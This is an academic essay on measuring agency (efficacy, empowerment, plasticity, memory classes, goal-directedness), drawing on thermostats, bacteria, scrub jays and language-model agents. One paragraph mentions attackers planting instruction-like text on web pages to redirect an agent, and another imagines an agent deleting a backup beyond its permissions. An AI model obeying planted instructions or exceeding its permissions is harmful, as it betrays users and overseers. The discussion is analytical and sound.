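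Two parts of this scale are doubtful. Monitoring does not reduce what an action changes unless the supervisor steps in, so a robot can have the same effects whether or not it is watched. Dung also gives a video-game program low efficacy because its environment is only virtual. That seems right for a game, but a program that deletes a hospital's appointment records also acts on a digital environment, and it soon affects patients. It would be better to say which environments a system can change than to rank all digital environments below physical ones.

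Operational autonomy covers both starting and continuing an activity without direction. Dung's minimal level of autonomy is close to this. He denies it to a chatbot that waits for a prompt, and grants it to animals and to game-playing programs that act continuously. His higher level also requires learning. It is clearer to grade learning separately, because a lighthouse lamp can run unattended for years without learning anything.

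Efficacy and operational autonomy can occur without each other. A weather station may take readings for months without instructions while changing almost nothing around it. An industrial press can flatten a steel sheet, but only when a worker pushes the button. A system can also lack autonomy in starting a task but have it in carrying the task out. For example, a language-model agent may do nothing until someone sends a request and then work through a hundred steps unaided.

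### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single measure of control that would apply to any combination of sensors and actuators. They defined empowerment as the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its later sensor states. For a sequence of n actions starting at time t,

E = max I(A_t, …, A_{t+n−1} ; S_{t+n})

where A stands for actions, S for the sensor state afterwards, and the maximum is over all probability distributions of action sequences. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a communication channel. Here the system is both the sender and the receiver, and the channel runs through its surroundings.

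If every action has a definite result, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of sensor states the system can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*. In their example, an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west, and its sensor registers its position. A move into a wall leaves it in place.

- In the open, five actions lead to five cells, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.
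- Beside one wall, one move fails and four cells remain within reach, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
- In a corner, two moves fail. Three cells remain, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

An agent in the open has 25 possible two-step action sequences, but they end in only 13 different cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. A limited sensor can reduce empowerment as much as walls do. If the agent in the open could detect only how far north it was, its five actions would have three distinguishable results, and its one-step empowerment would fall to 1.58 bits, the same as in the corner.

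Noise also lowers empowerment. If a lever sets a lamp to the chosen state nine times in ten, a person who can pull the lever and see the lamp has 0.53 bits of empowerment. The calculation is the same as for the dirt sensor, but here the information passes from the action to the sensor.

Salge and colleagues describe another grid world with a box in the middle. An agent that can push the box but not sense it has the same empowerment everywhere, as if there were no box. If the agent can also sense the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places. If the box cannot be moved, it only blocks the agent's path, and empowerment is lower near it whether or not the agent can sense it.

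Empowerment also depends on how many steps are considered. Salge and colleagues reproduce a 10-by-10 maze from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, equivalent to about 11 and 46 reachable cells. With 100 steps, the agent could reach every cell from any starting point. Its empowerment would then be log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, everywhere in the maze, so the measure would no longer distinguish a dead end from a central junction.

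Empowerment describes what a system could do if its actions were chosen freely, regardless of what it actually does. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the control a system could have in principle its objective empowerment, and the control it believes it has its subjective empowerment. The two can differ. Someone turning the dial of a disconnected thermostat may believe they control the temperature, even though the dial has no effect on it.

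For the same reason, empowerment measures neither operational autonomy nor efficacy. A remote-controlled car and a self-driving car with the same motors and sensors have the same empowerment, although the remote-controlled car never moves without instructions. A person with locked-in syndrome whose carers follow her eye signals may have considerable empowerment, since she sees the results of her requests. Her efficacy is still low because her carers perform the actions.

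### Plasticity, the influence of observation on action

A system's surroundings also influence what it does. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as the extent to which a system's observations influence its actions. In neuroscience, the word usually refers to changes in neural circuits, which are a basis of memory, but by this definition even a thermostat with no memory is plastic. A sprinkler that runs on a timer has no plasticity, because its actions depend only on how much time has passed.

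To handle influence in both directions, they build on a quantity called directed information. For two sequences X and Y,

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, X_i ; Y_i | Y₁, …, Y_{i−1})

Each term measures how much the X sequence so far reveals about the next item of Y, beyond what earlier items of Y already reveal. The paper generalises the formula so that the two sequences can cover different stretches of time. The formula gives empowerment when X is the system's actions and Y is its observations, and plasticity when the two are swapped. A system's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If two people play poker and each is the other's environment, one player's plasticity is the other's empowerment.

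Abel and colleagues also prove that the two quantities limit each other. Over a window of n steps,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × min(log₂ |A|, log₂ |O|)

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The reason is that the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the total mutual information between actions and observations, which cannot exceed what the smaller set can carry. Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. In the last room the lever controls the light completely, and in the rooms between it has partial control. The mouse sees only the light in its own room. In the first room the light always brings news to which the mouse could respond. In the last room it shows the mouse only what the mouse itself did.

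The limit holds only when both quantities cover the same stretch of time, so an agent can spend one period mainly learning about its surroundings and another mainly changing them. It also concerns one particular agent in one particular environment, and does not take the maximum over possible behaviours that made empowerment a measure of what a system could do. It therefore limits how much information actually flows in each direction, so a rat's ability to move things does not make it less able to respond to what it sees.

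Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, every agent has zero plasticity in an environment where nothing happens by chance, because its own actions already fix what it will observe. Even a rat steering by sight through an unchanging maze would score zero. An experimenter could avoid this by moving the walls at random. Abel and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much observations influence memory or other internal states.

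"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" speculates that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity (how much its inputs affect its outputs) and its empowerment (how much its outputs affect its later inputs) are both above zero. This excludes an ordinary payroll program, whose payslips do not affect what it reads next. But the proposal is too broad, because a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If a thermostat has some of both, so does the room it heats, and the room would be an agent too. Distinguishing the agent from its surroundings needs another criterion, such as the self-made boundary and internal standard of success that Barandiaran and colleagues require.

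### Differences that matter

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not reward. The same is true of the other two measures. A sensor that distinguishes poison from food carries 1 bit if the two are equally likely, as does one that distinguishes two equally likely shades of wallpaper. Klyubin and colleagues note that selection for empowerment would preserve an animal's ability to make a flash it could see in the dark, whether or not the ability was useful.

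Brizio and Tirassa (2016) point out in *Biological Agency* that each organism deals with only a small part of the world, and that most of what happens right next to a shrimp is irrelevant to it. Radiation may kill an organism that cannot detect or respond to it. A measure based on that organism's sensors and actions leaves out something its survival depends on, while counting many differences that do not affect its life.

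Salge and colleagues defend empowerment as a rough guide to value. Someone with no bottle to open today is still better off having a corkscrew, because more options usually leave a person better prepared. They accept that this fails when the desired state offers few options. A hibernating animal, for example, may be safest in a narrow burrow where it can hardly move.

Another remedy is to count only the relevant sensor states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for this by defining a sensor that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. The measure then reflects what matters, but somebody must first decide which parts those are. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) expresses empowerment in units that allow comparison with log₂ N, the uncertainty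 about which of N goals a person has. Even if the two values are equal, she may not be able to achieve her goals. For example, she might be able to reach eight rooms and have eight possible goals, which is 3 bits in each case, but be unable to achieve any of the goals in any of the rooms.

### Four systems compared

| System | What it can detect | What it can change | Operational autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
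| Light switch | a press | one lamp | none: acts only when pressed |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | obstacles, drops and, in some models, its place on a map | dirt and its own position | can start on a schedule and finish a run unaided |
| Rat | objects, smells, sounds, places and other animals | its position, food, nest and other animals | starts and carries on its own activity throughout life |
| Language-model agent | the contents of files and web pages it opens | files, accounts and whatever its programs can reach | usually starts on request, then carries on for many steps |

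The light switch is a detection system with one cue and one response. On its own it has no empowerment, because the lamp does not press the switch. If the surroundings include a person who turns the light off when it is too bright, the switch's output affects its later input. The switch then has some empowerment and some plasticity, and would count as an agent under the proposal by Abel and colleagues.

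A robot vacuum cleaner that works out its position from wheel movements, bumps and camera images comes closer to robust tracking. Whether it also has constancy depends on the model. One could test this by moving a chair or dimming the lights and checking whether the robot still treats the room as the same one. The rat has constancies and a wide range of responses, and it acts without anyone starting it.

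The language-model agent is harder to classify. One could test it by presenting the same price as a line in a table, as a sentence and as an image, and checking whether it makes the same purchase each time. Success would resemble constancy, but Burge's constancies belong to automatic sensory processes that do not depend on concepts, and reading a price list depends on them. Robust tracking is an easier standard to apply. The web is a hostile environment in Sterelny's sense, because people can plant text that looks like an instruction from the user. An agent that compares such text with the original request and with other pages before acting does something similar to a reed warbler checking an egg.

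A software agent's empowerment can be enormous for trivial reasons. If it can fill a file with 1,000 characters, choosing each from 64 symbols, and then read the file back, it has at least 6,000 bits of empowerment, even though nearly all possible files would be gibberish. If it can also delete a backup that it has no permission to read, it may detect the loss only through a short confirmation message, so this ability adds almost nothing to its empowerment. The deletion does count towards the agent's efficacy, which is the better guide to how much damage the agent could do.

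## Memory and learning: how the past changes the response

A rat that fell ill after eating a food will refuse it the next time, although the food looks and smells the same, because the rat has changed. Memory, in the broad sense that biologists and engineers share, is any internal change through which earlier inputs affect later responses. Learning is usually defined more narrowly, as a change in how a system responds that comes from experience and improves its results by some standard, such as finding more food or making fewer errors.

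### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems by how much their past affects the way they process input. They distrust behaviour as a guide to agency because two systems can behave alike for very different internal reasons. They also want a test that applies equally to neurons in a dish, electronic circuits and software.

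In a Class I system, the output depends only on the present input:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

I(t) is the input at time t, R(t) is the output, and ε(t) is random noise that averages to zero. The gain α(t) is the factor by which the system multiplies its input. It may drift over time, but never because of the input. An ordinary resistor works this way. Anyone who knows the gain can work out the input from the output, apart from the noise.

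In a Class II system, a fixed transformation T replaces the gain:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

T can filter or reshape the input so much that nobody could recover it from the output. Class II systems also have an internal state, so their response depends on both past and present inputs, but they always combine the two in the same way.

In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

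T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

The update rule G revises T after each output, so the agent may transform the same input differently next time. One of the paper's examples is Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

Kagan and colleagues propose that a system must be Class III to be an agent, but they say this is not sufficient. A Class III system may also lack learning, a term they reserve for changes that serve a goal or increase a reward.

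### Three simulated devices

The paper illustrates each class with a simulation. The simulated thermostat, which stands for Class I, switches between two gains:

α(t) = α_off [1 − s(t)] + α_on s(t)

In the simulation, s(t) alternates between 0 and 1 at regular intervals, whatever the input. This resembles an amplifier on a timer more than a thermostat, which turns the heating on because the room is cold. The simulation illustrates how a memoryless device behaves, but it isn't evidence that real thermostats belong in Class I.

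The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. If M is the resistance and η an internal state between 0 and 1,

M(η) = M_off (1 − η) + M_on η

dη/dt = (M_off / β) × V / M(η) − kη

The voltage V drives a current through the device. This current shifts η, which decays when the voltage is off. The constants β and k set the strength of the shift and the speed of the decay. Suppose M_off is 100 ohms and M_on is 10 ohms. One volt then produces 10 milliamps if η is 0, but about 18 milliamps if earlier voltages have raised η to 0.5.

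For Class III, the paper adds slow adjustments to the same component. The voltage becomes V = A u + b, where u is the incoming signal, A amplifies it and b shifts it up or down. The shift changes according to

db/dt = γ (η* − η̄)

where η̄ is a running average of the internal state, η* is a target value and γ sets the speed. If the state has been below its target on average, b rises; if it has been above, b falls. A similar equation changes A when the variability of the device's activity departs from a target.

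Kagan and colleagues test each device for memory by feeding it a smoothly rising and falling input and plotting output against input. If the output depends only on the present input, the rising and falling halves of the wave trace the same line. If it also depends on past inputs, the same input gives one output on the way up and another on the way down, and the plot forms a loop. The timer-driven device produces two straight lines, one for each gain. The memristor retraces a single loop, and the adaptive memristor draws a loop that shifts and changes shape from cycle to cycle. The loops indicate that a device has memory but, as Kagan and colleagues acknowledge, don't measure how much of the past it retains.

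Two more tests check for adaptation. The first measures the delay between a reversal of the input and the matching reversal of the output. This delay is zero for the timer-driven device, small and constant for the memristor, and slowly growing for the adaptive memristor. The second test feeds in a wave whose frequency rises from 0.1 to 10 hertz, and fits a straight line to the output plotted against the input for each successive four-second stretch. The slope of each line is the device's gain during that stretch. The gain settles to a constant for the ordinary memristor but rises markedly after about 30 seconds for the adaptive one.

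A drifting gain does not by itself show adaptation. The paper lists the low-pass filter, a simple circuit that passes slow signals and blocks fast ones, as a Class II system. If the filter starts blocking at around 1 hertz, the same test would show its gain falling from about 0.99 to about 0.01 as the frequency rises, although nothing in the circuit has changed. A Class I device's gain can also drift, because its equation allows α to change for outside reasons, such as a warming room. A better test would be to give two identical devices different inputs for a while, keep everything else equal, and then compare their responses to the same signal. A difference would show that past inputs affect the response, but not whether they changed a state or a rule.

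### Where the classes overlap

The paper puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but engineers commonly use the two names for the same device. A thermostat with one switching point does differ from a thermostat with two, however. Suppose the first turns the heating on below 20 °C and off above it, while the second turns it on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C and changes nothing in between. At 20 °C the second thermostat may be heating or not, depending on which limit the room reached last. It therefore has one bit of memory, which is enough to stop the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

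Even the thermostat with one switching point fits badly in Class I. It responds to 15 °C and 16 °C in the same way, so nobody could recover the temperature from its output, and the paper lists thresholding as something a Class II transformation can do. The scheme uses two criteria, memory and the loss of information about the input, but a system can meet one without the other. A circuit that squares its input has no memory, but it gives the same output for 3 and −3. A counter that outputs the running total of its inputs has memory, but each input can be recovered by subtracting the previous total from the current one.

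The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on what one counts as the system's state. Take a device with the rule

R_t = w_t I_t

w_{t+1} = w_t − 0.1 R_t

If w starts at 1 and the input is always 1, the outputs are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. People who agree about everything the device does can still classify it differently. Those who regard w as part of the rule put it in Class III, because the rule changes with each output, while those who regard w as an internal state put it in Class II, because the two equations never change.

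Any Class III system allows the same redescription. If z_t contains both its state and the adjustable parts of its rule, then, leaving out noise,

R_t = F(z_t, I_t)

z_{t+1} = H(z_t, I_t)

with F and H fixed. For the adaptive memristor, z would contain η, A, b and the running averages. Kagan and colleagues reason in this way themselves when they classify the ordinary memristor. Its response to a given voltage changes with its history, but they call its transformation fixed because the form and constants of its equations stay the same. This is equally true of the adaptive memristor once A and b count as state. It is also true of a recurrent neural network (a network that feeds some of its activity back into itself) after training has ended, though the paper lists such networks in Class III.

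Membership in Class III is meant to be necessary for agency. But if everything that changes counts as state, no system belongs in Class III, and not even a rat could be an agent. Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of a system, so they need a principled way to separate rule from state.

One way to identify a system's rule is by how slowly its variables change. In the adaptive memristor, η changes quickly while A and b change slowly, so it is natural to call A and b the rule. But other systems may have variables that change at every speed in between, which would make any dividing line between fast and slow arbitrary.

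Another way to distinguish adaptation from the ordinary response is to look for a separate part that does the adjusting. In *Adaptive Control* (1987), the control engineer Karl Johan Åström describes an adaptive regulator as two loops. The inner loop is an ordinary regulator acting on some process, such as the heating of a tank. The outer loop estimates how the process responds and resets the regulator's parameters accordingly. An engineer can let the outer loop run until the regulator performs well, then disconnect that loop and leave the regulator with its current settings. An experimenter who can switch off adaptation without stopping the ordinary response has a good reason to distinguish the two. But this depends on how the system is built, and the parts may be harder to separate in a brain.

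Adaptation also makes a practical difference. Someone steering a boat may not know whether pushing the tiller left turns the boat left or right, and a fixed policy of pushing left to go left will fail if the connection is reversed. Åström shows that ordinary feedback with a constant gain cannot handle a simple process in which the direction of the effect is unknown. A controller can handle it by trying an action, observing the effect and revising its estimate. Åström still classes adaptive controllers as nonlinear feedback systems, treating the regulator and the part that adjusts it as one larger system. Adaptive controllers have this advantage however they are classified, so it seems more useful to ask what a system retains from the past, for how long, and what it can do with it than which class it belongs to.

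### A few seconds in the life of a bacterium

*E. coli* swims in runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that turn it in a random direction. When a run takes it towards more of an attractant, such as a nutrient, the run lasts longer, so the cell drifts towards the attractant. Most bacteria are too small to compare concentrations at their two ends, according to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, so they compare the present concentration with that of the recent past. This requires what the paper calls a rudimentary form of memory.

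Segall (1985), in *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation*, measured this memory. He attached cells to glass by a single flagellum, the rotating filament that propels them, so that the motor turned the whole cell. Counterclockwise rotation corresponds to running and clockwise rotation to tumbling. He then released a brief pulse of attractant from a fine pipette. Within about 0.2 seconds, the cells began to spend more time rotating counterclockwise. They then spent less time rotating that way than before the pulse, and returned to normal within five seconds.

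In *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986), Segall, Block and Berg concluded that the cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative weight, and responds to the difference. A simplified version of the calculation is

D = (average over the past second) − (average over the three seconds before)

D is zero at any constant concentration, no matter how high. If the concentration rises by one unit per second, the recent average is 2 units above the earlier one, and the cell is likely to keep running. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* also ensures a zero result at constant concentration in its simulations, by making the weights over the whole memory add up to zero.

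The cell keeps its record of the past in chemical modifications of its receptor proteins, as NWO-I's *Dynamics of a microbe's memory revealed by light* (2010) explains. The 1986 experiments support this by showing what happens in mutants without the enzymes that make and reverse these modifications by adding and removing methyl groups (small chemical tags). The mutants responded to the past second much as normal cells did, but they did not compare it with the seconds before.

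Another mutant had a memory that extended at least 40 seconds into the past, which is probably a handicap. A cell changes direction dozens of times in 40 seconds, so most of what the mutant remembers concerns directions it is no longer swimming in. The right length of memory depends on how fast the system's situation changes, so a longer memory should not automatically get a higher grade.

Moving up a chemical gradient doesn't always require memory. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* describes how cells on a surface can compare concentrations along the length of their bodies. An observer who saw only two bacteria moving towards sugar could not tell which one was using memory.

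*E. coli* is hard to place in Kagan and colleagues' scheme, although they modelled their adaptive memristor on how biological receptors adjust their sensitivity. The bacterium belongs in Class III if the methyl groups alter its rule, but in Class II if they are its internal state. These experiments don't show learning under either description, because the cell doesn't need to get better at making the comparison.

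### Learned associations

A learned association links a cue or an action to what has followed it. *Episodic memory in animals?* gives the example of a rat that learns to press the left lever for water and the right one for food. The rat learns this pairing from training rather than inheriting it in its genes, so another rat trained with the levers swapped should learn the opposite.

In a simple model of such learning, the animal stores a value v for each action and corrects it after each trial:

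v_new = v_old + a (r − v_old)

where r is the reward received and a is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If a is 0.2 and each press earns a reward of 1, v goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49, and approaches 1. If the lever stops working, v falls again.

The stored value summarises how well an action has been rewarded, with more weight on recent trials, but it doesn't preserve the trials themselves. For example, v = 0.49 doesn't show when a rat pressed the lever or how often. Even a rat that learns from one event need not remember it. If it avoids a food after one illness, it may have kept only an aversion to the taste.

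### What, where and when

Episodic memory is memory of a particular event that one has experienced. In humans it often comes with a feeling of reliving the event. No one can observe that feeling in an animal, so researchers test for "episodic-like" memory, which they define by behaviour. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* lists three requirements: the animal must recall what happened, where and when; combine these into one representation; and be able to use the information in ways that were not fixed when it was stored.

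Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested scrub jays, birds that hide food and recover it later. The jays preferred wax worms to peanuts, but had learned that worms decay after several days. Each bird hid one food in one side of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in the other side. Four hours after that, it could search both sides. Worms hidden second had then been buried for 4 hours and should still be fresh, while worms hidden first had been buried for 124 hours and should have decayed.

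Before the test, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds could not rely on sight or smell. They also used a new tray for every trial, so a bird could not learn that one place was good. Five birds in this group had hidden both foods. Four of the five searched the worm side first when the worms were 4 hours old, and all five searched the peanut side first when the worms were 124 hours old.

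Faster forgetting of the worms than the peanuts is a poor explanation of the first group's choice, because a second group evidently still remembered where the worms were after 124 hours. These birds went through the same procedure, except that during training the experimenters always replaced old worms with fresh ones, so the birds never learned that worms decay. All of them searched the worm side first after both delays. In a third group, old worms disappeared during training instead of decaying. After the long delay, 29% of these birds searched the peanut side first, a weaker version of the first group's effect.

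The jays' memory is also flexible. According to *Why might animals remember?*, when jays find some food decaying at an unexpected rate, they change their predictions about other food of the same kind. This would be hard to explain if hiding a worm only created a fixed tendency to return to the spot. It doesn't show that a jay plans a future meal when it hides the worm.

When a bird has only two places to search, avoiding one means choosing the other, whether or not it expects food there. To address this remaining weakness, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, gave jays four trays, two of which had never held food. Only four of the eleven jays completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four searched the worm tray first. After 76 hours, only one searched the pine nut tray first, as expected by chance. Over the whole 76-hour test, the birds searched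 the nut tray most, as predicted, but the change in preference between delays was not statistically significant.

Worsfold and colleagues say that their results increase confidence in the earlier findings. They tested four birds, so the increase can only be small, and the first searches after the long delay are also consistent with the birds' memory of the worms fading. The 1998 group that always received fresh worms is still the stronger evidence against fading.

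Animals can also succeed at memory tasks without remembering events. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that the chimpanzees found rewards by associating them with locations. Finding the food therefore didn't show that they knew what was in each place and how long it had been there.

### Three stores in a language-model agent

A language-model agent can retain information in its trained weights, in its context and in external stores. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. Developers usually keep them fixed once the model is in use, so conversations don't change them. The information in the weights is closer to general knowledge than to a record of events.

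The context is the text the model receives on a given turn, including its instructions, earlier messages and the results of tools. If a user says that "blick" means a late invoice, the model can use the word correctly for as long as the definition stays in the context. The model's weights stay the same, and only the text they process has changed. Space in the context is limited, so during a long task the software may have to cut or summarise older material, and a detail that seemed unimportant can disappear.

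External stores are files, databases and notes that outlast the context. For a fact to help later, the agent has to save it, find it at the right moment, and use it correctly. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds about 73% of the time. The size of a store is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent remembers.

An experimenter can separate the stores by removing one and seeing what is lost, much as studies of bacterial mutants separated memory from immediate response. She might tell the agent an invented fact, such as a door code, and ask for it later under different conditions.

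| What the agent still has | What a correct answer would show |
|---|---|
| Weights only | a lucky guess, or a leak from somewhere else |
| Weights and the original context | it can use what it was recently told |
| Weights, a new context and its saved notes | it saved the fact, found it and used it |

The jay experiment could also be adapted to test an agent's memory for "when". The agent would record two price quotes, one valid for a day and the other for a month, and choose between them after either four hours or a week. The model can't directly tell a short pause from a long one unless the software supplies the date. If the agent passes with dated notes but fails without them, its memory for "when" depends on its software.

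Whether an external note changes an agent's rule or only its state depends on whether we consider the whole agent or just the model. Suppose an agent loses money on an expired quote and writes in its instruction file, "Always check the date first." From then on it handles every quote differently. The agent as a whole includes the file, so it has adopted a new rule because of the loss, even though the model's weights are fixed and the sentence is only more input to them.

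## Goal-directedness: how to tell pursuit of a goal from mere regularity

A language-model agent that checks the date on every price quote may be trying to avoid losses, or it may only be following a line in its instruction file. Its purchases could look the same either way. A system is goal-directed if it tends to reach or stay in certain states from many starting points, even when disturbed. Many regular processes do this to some extent without seeming to pursue anything.

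### Purpose, feedback and prediction

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose by what an observer can see from outside. They examined how an object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) relates to its input (outside events that change the object), and deliberately ignored its internal structure. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

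They classify behaviour by a series of divisions:

- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's flight is passive.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is some definite relation to another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback guides it, which means that the remaining distance from the goal corrects the movement. A frog striking at a fly cannot correct its strike once it has begun, so the strike is purposeful but not teleological.
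- Behaviour guided by feedback may also be predictive. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to.

On this scheme, a thermostat's behaviour is purposeful and uses feedback but is not predictive. The scheme's weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a clock has a purpose, because its hands do not move towards any final state. But somebody could interpret the hands as trying to reach noon and then starting again. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the phrase is vague, but defend the concept of purpose as unavoidable and useful.

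### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers have looked for more definite marks of a goal. One is persistence, which means continuing towards an end, or returning to it, after a disturbance. Another is plasticity, which here means reaching the same end by different means (Abel and colleagues use the word for the influence of observations on actions). According to *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt relied on something like plasticity when he argued that the movements involved in greeting a friend can vary without limit, so a description of the physical forces misses what the movements have in common.

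A ball in a bowl has both marks to some degree. It reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, returns after a push, and rolls round a small pebble. But it can only take routes that lead downhill. A low wall across its path will stop it, whereas a rat that meets a barrier in front of food may walk away from the food to get round it. An obstacle that requires moving away from the goal is therefore a better test than a push.

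Even so, the difference is one of degree. If someone shakes the bowl, the ball will eventually go over the side, and a robot vacuum cleaner that turns at random escapes from corners in much the same way. A ball and a thermostat differ more clearly in how they work. Turning the dial changes the thermostat's target temperature without modifying the room or the boiler, whereas changing where the ball comes to rest requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. However, identifying this difference requires looking at the mechanism, which the 1943 scheme was meant to avoid.

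### The intentional stance

Dennett argues that we should attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He distinguishes three ways of predicting behaviour. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's composition, and in the design stance, we use what the system was designed to do. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

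*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of several systems. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the whole path more easily. The same applies to the ball in the bowl. The policy network of AlphaGo, a go-playing program, is at the other extreme. It is a purely reactive mapping from positions to moves, and a mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat when it is cold", and the goal-based one, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple.

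*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, and perhaps indispensable for explaining them, this is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. The evidence is stronger when the ascription works across a wider range of conditions. If it works only under familiar conditions, the system may just be following a simpler regularity that happens to match the supposed goal in those conditions.

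### Real agents and as-if agents

Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes a similar dispute among biologists and philosophers about organisms. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the claim that organisms are real agents from the claim that they merely act as if they were. He suspects that "agency" is often a fancy name for flexible behaviour, which biologists have always recognised. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues in *Free Agents* (2023) that agency evolved. He defines it as the capacity to act for reasons of one's own. He believes that all organisms can be genuine causes of change, and that their genes do not simply control them.

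The essay describes a hare fleeing from a fox. The hare's genes may make it cautious, but they probably don't determine whether it darts left or right. The essay concludes that the hare is really trying to escape, and that it acquired this goal only when the fox appeared. The philosopher James DiFrisco thinks that talk of an organism's decisions is shorthand for a mechanism, which can itself take context into account. He attributes the hare's goal-directedness to natural selection, and thinks the claim that organisms devise their own goals can't be tested unless the organisms can report their mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that the agency she has in mind doesn't involve conscious desire or intention, and that the hypothesis that it exists can be tested.

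Mitchell and DiFrisco could agree about every movement the hare makes and every signal in its brain, and to that extent they disagree about words. But it is also a factual question whether a goal helps cause the hare's behaviour or only appears in an observer's summary of it. Something in the hare's nervous system might represent the cover it is running to, and altering this might redirect the run. An experimenter could also move the cover, so DiFrisco seems too quick to call the matter untestable. A positive result would not satisfy anyone who thinks real agency requires self-conscious reflection on one's options, a requirement that Okasha's doubts suggest.

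Mitchell accepts that biologists still need a proper theory of agency. His colleague Henry Potter thinks the best way forward is to develop empirical measures of agency's different dimensions. Computer scientists have proposed several such measures for goal-directedness.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it is trying to achieve. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

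P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same for all the devices.

They test this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent heads for one balloon but sometimes makes mistakes. Each possible device responds only to the contents of the cell ahead and its own last move. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, their reported likelihoods favour an agent by about 940 to 1. When it takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 needed, the odds rise to about 98,000 to 1. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even an inefficient route there is unlikely to be an accident.

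When the triangle runs in circles or turns whenever it meets a wall, the device hypothesis explains its path better than the agent hypothesis does. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes the turning better than a desire to avoid walls does. In another run, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon and then switches to the green one. The device hypothesis explains this path better than the hypothesis of an agent with a single fixed goal, but worse than that of an agent that can change its goal. Each possible change of goal lowers the probability of the agent hypothesis, so that hypothesis cannot fit just any path by assuming a new goal at every step.

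The calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that randomly chosen moves come from a device, although neither the device hypothesis nor the agent hypothesis describes them well. It only compares how well the two hypotheses fit. The result also depends on which agents and devices the observer includes, as a simpler case shows.

### A walker and its target

Suppose a walker on open ground takes ten steps, nine of them east, towards a target. The agent hypothesis gives a probability of 0.7 to a step towards the target and 0.1 to a step in each of the other three directions. A random device takes each direction with a probability of 0.25. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

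(0.7⁹ × 0.1) / 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 4,231

Starting from even odds, the probability that the walker is an agent is therefore about 99.98%. But a random device is a weak alternative to test against. A device that steps east with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1 fits the ten steps exactly as well as the agent does. A thousand more steps would not distinguish the two if the target stayed in the east.

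The observer can distinguish an agent pursuing the target from a device biased toward the east by moving the target to the north. If nine of the next ten steps are north and one is south, the evidence favors the agent hypothesis over the biased device by 7⁹, or about 40 million to 1. If nine are east and one is south, it favors the biased device by the same factor.

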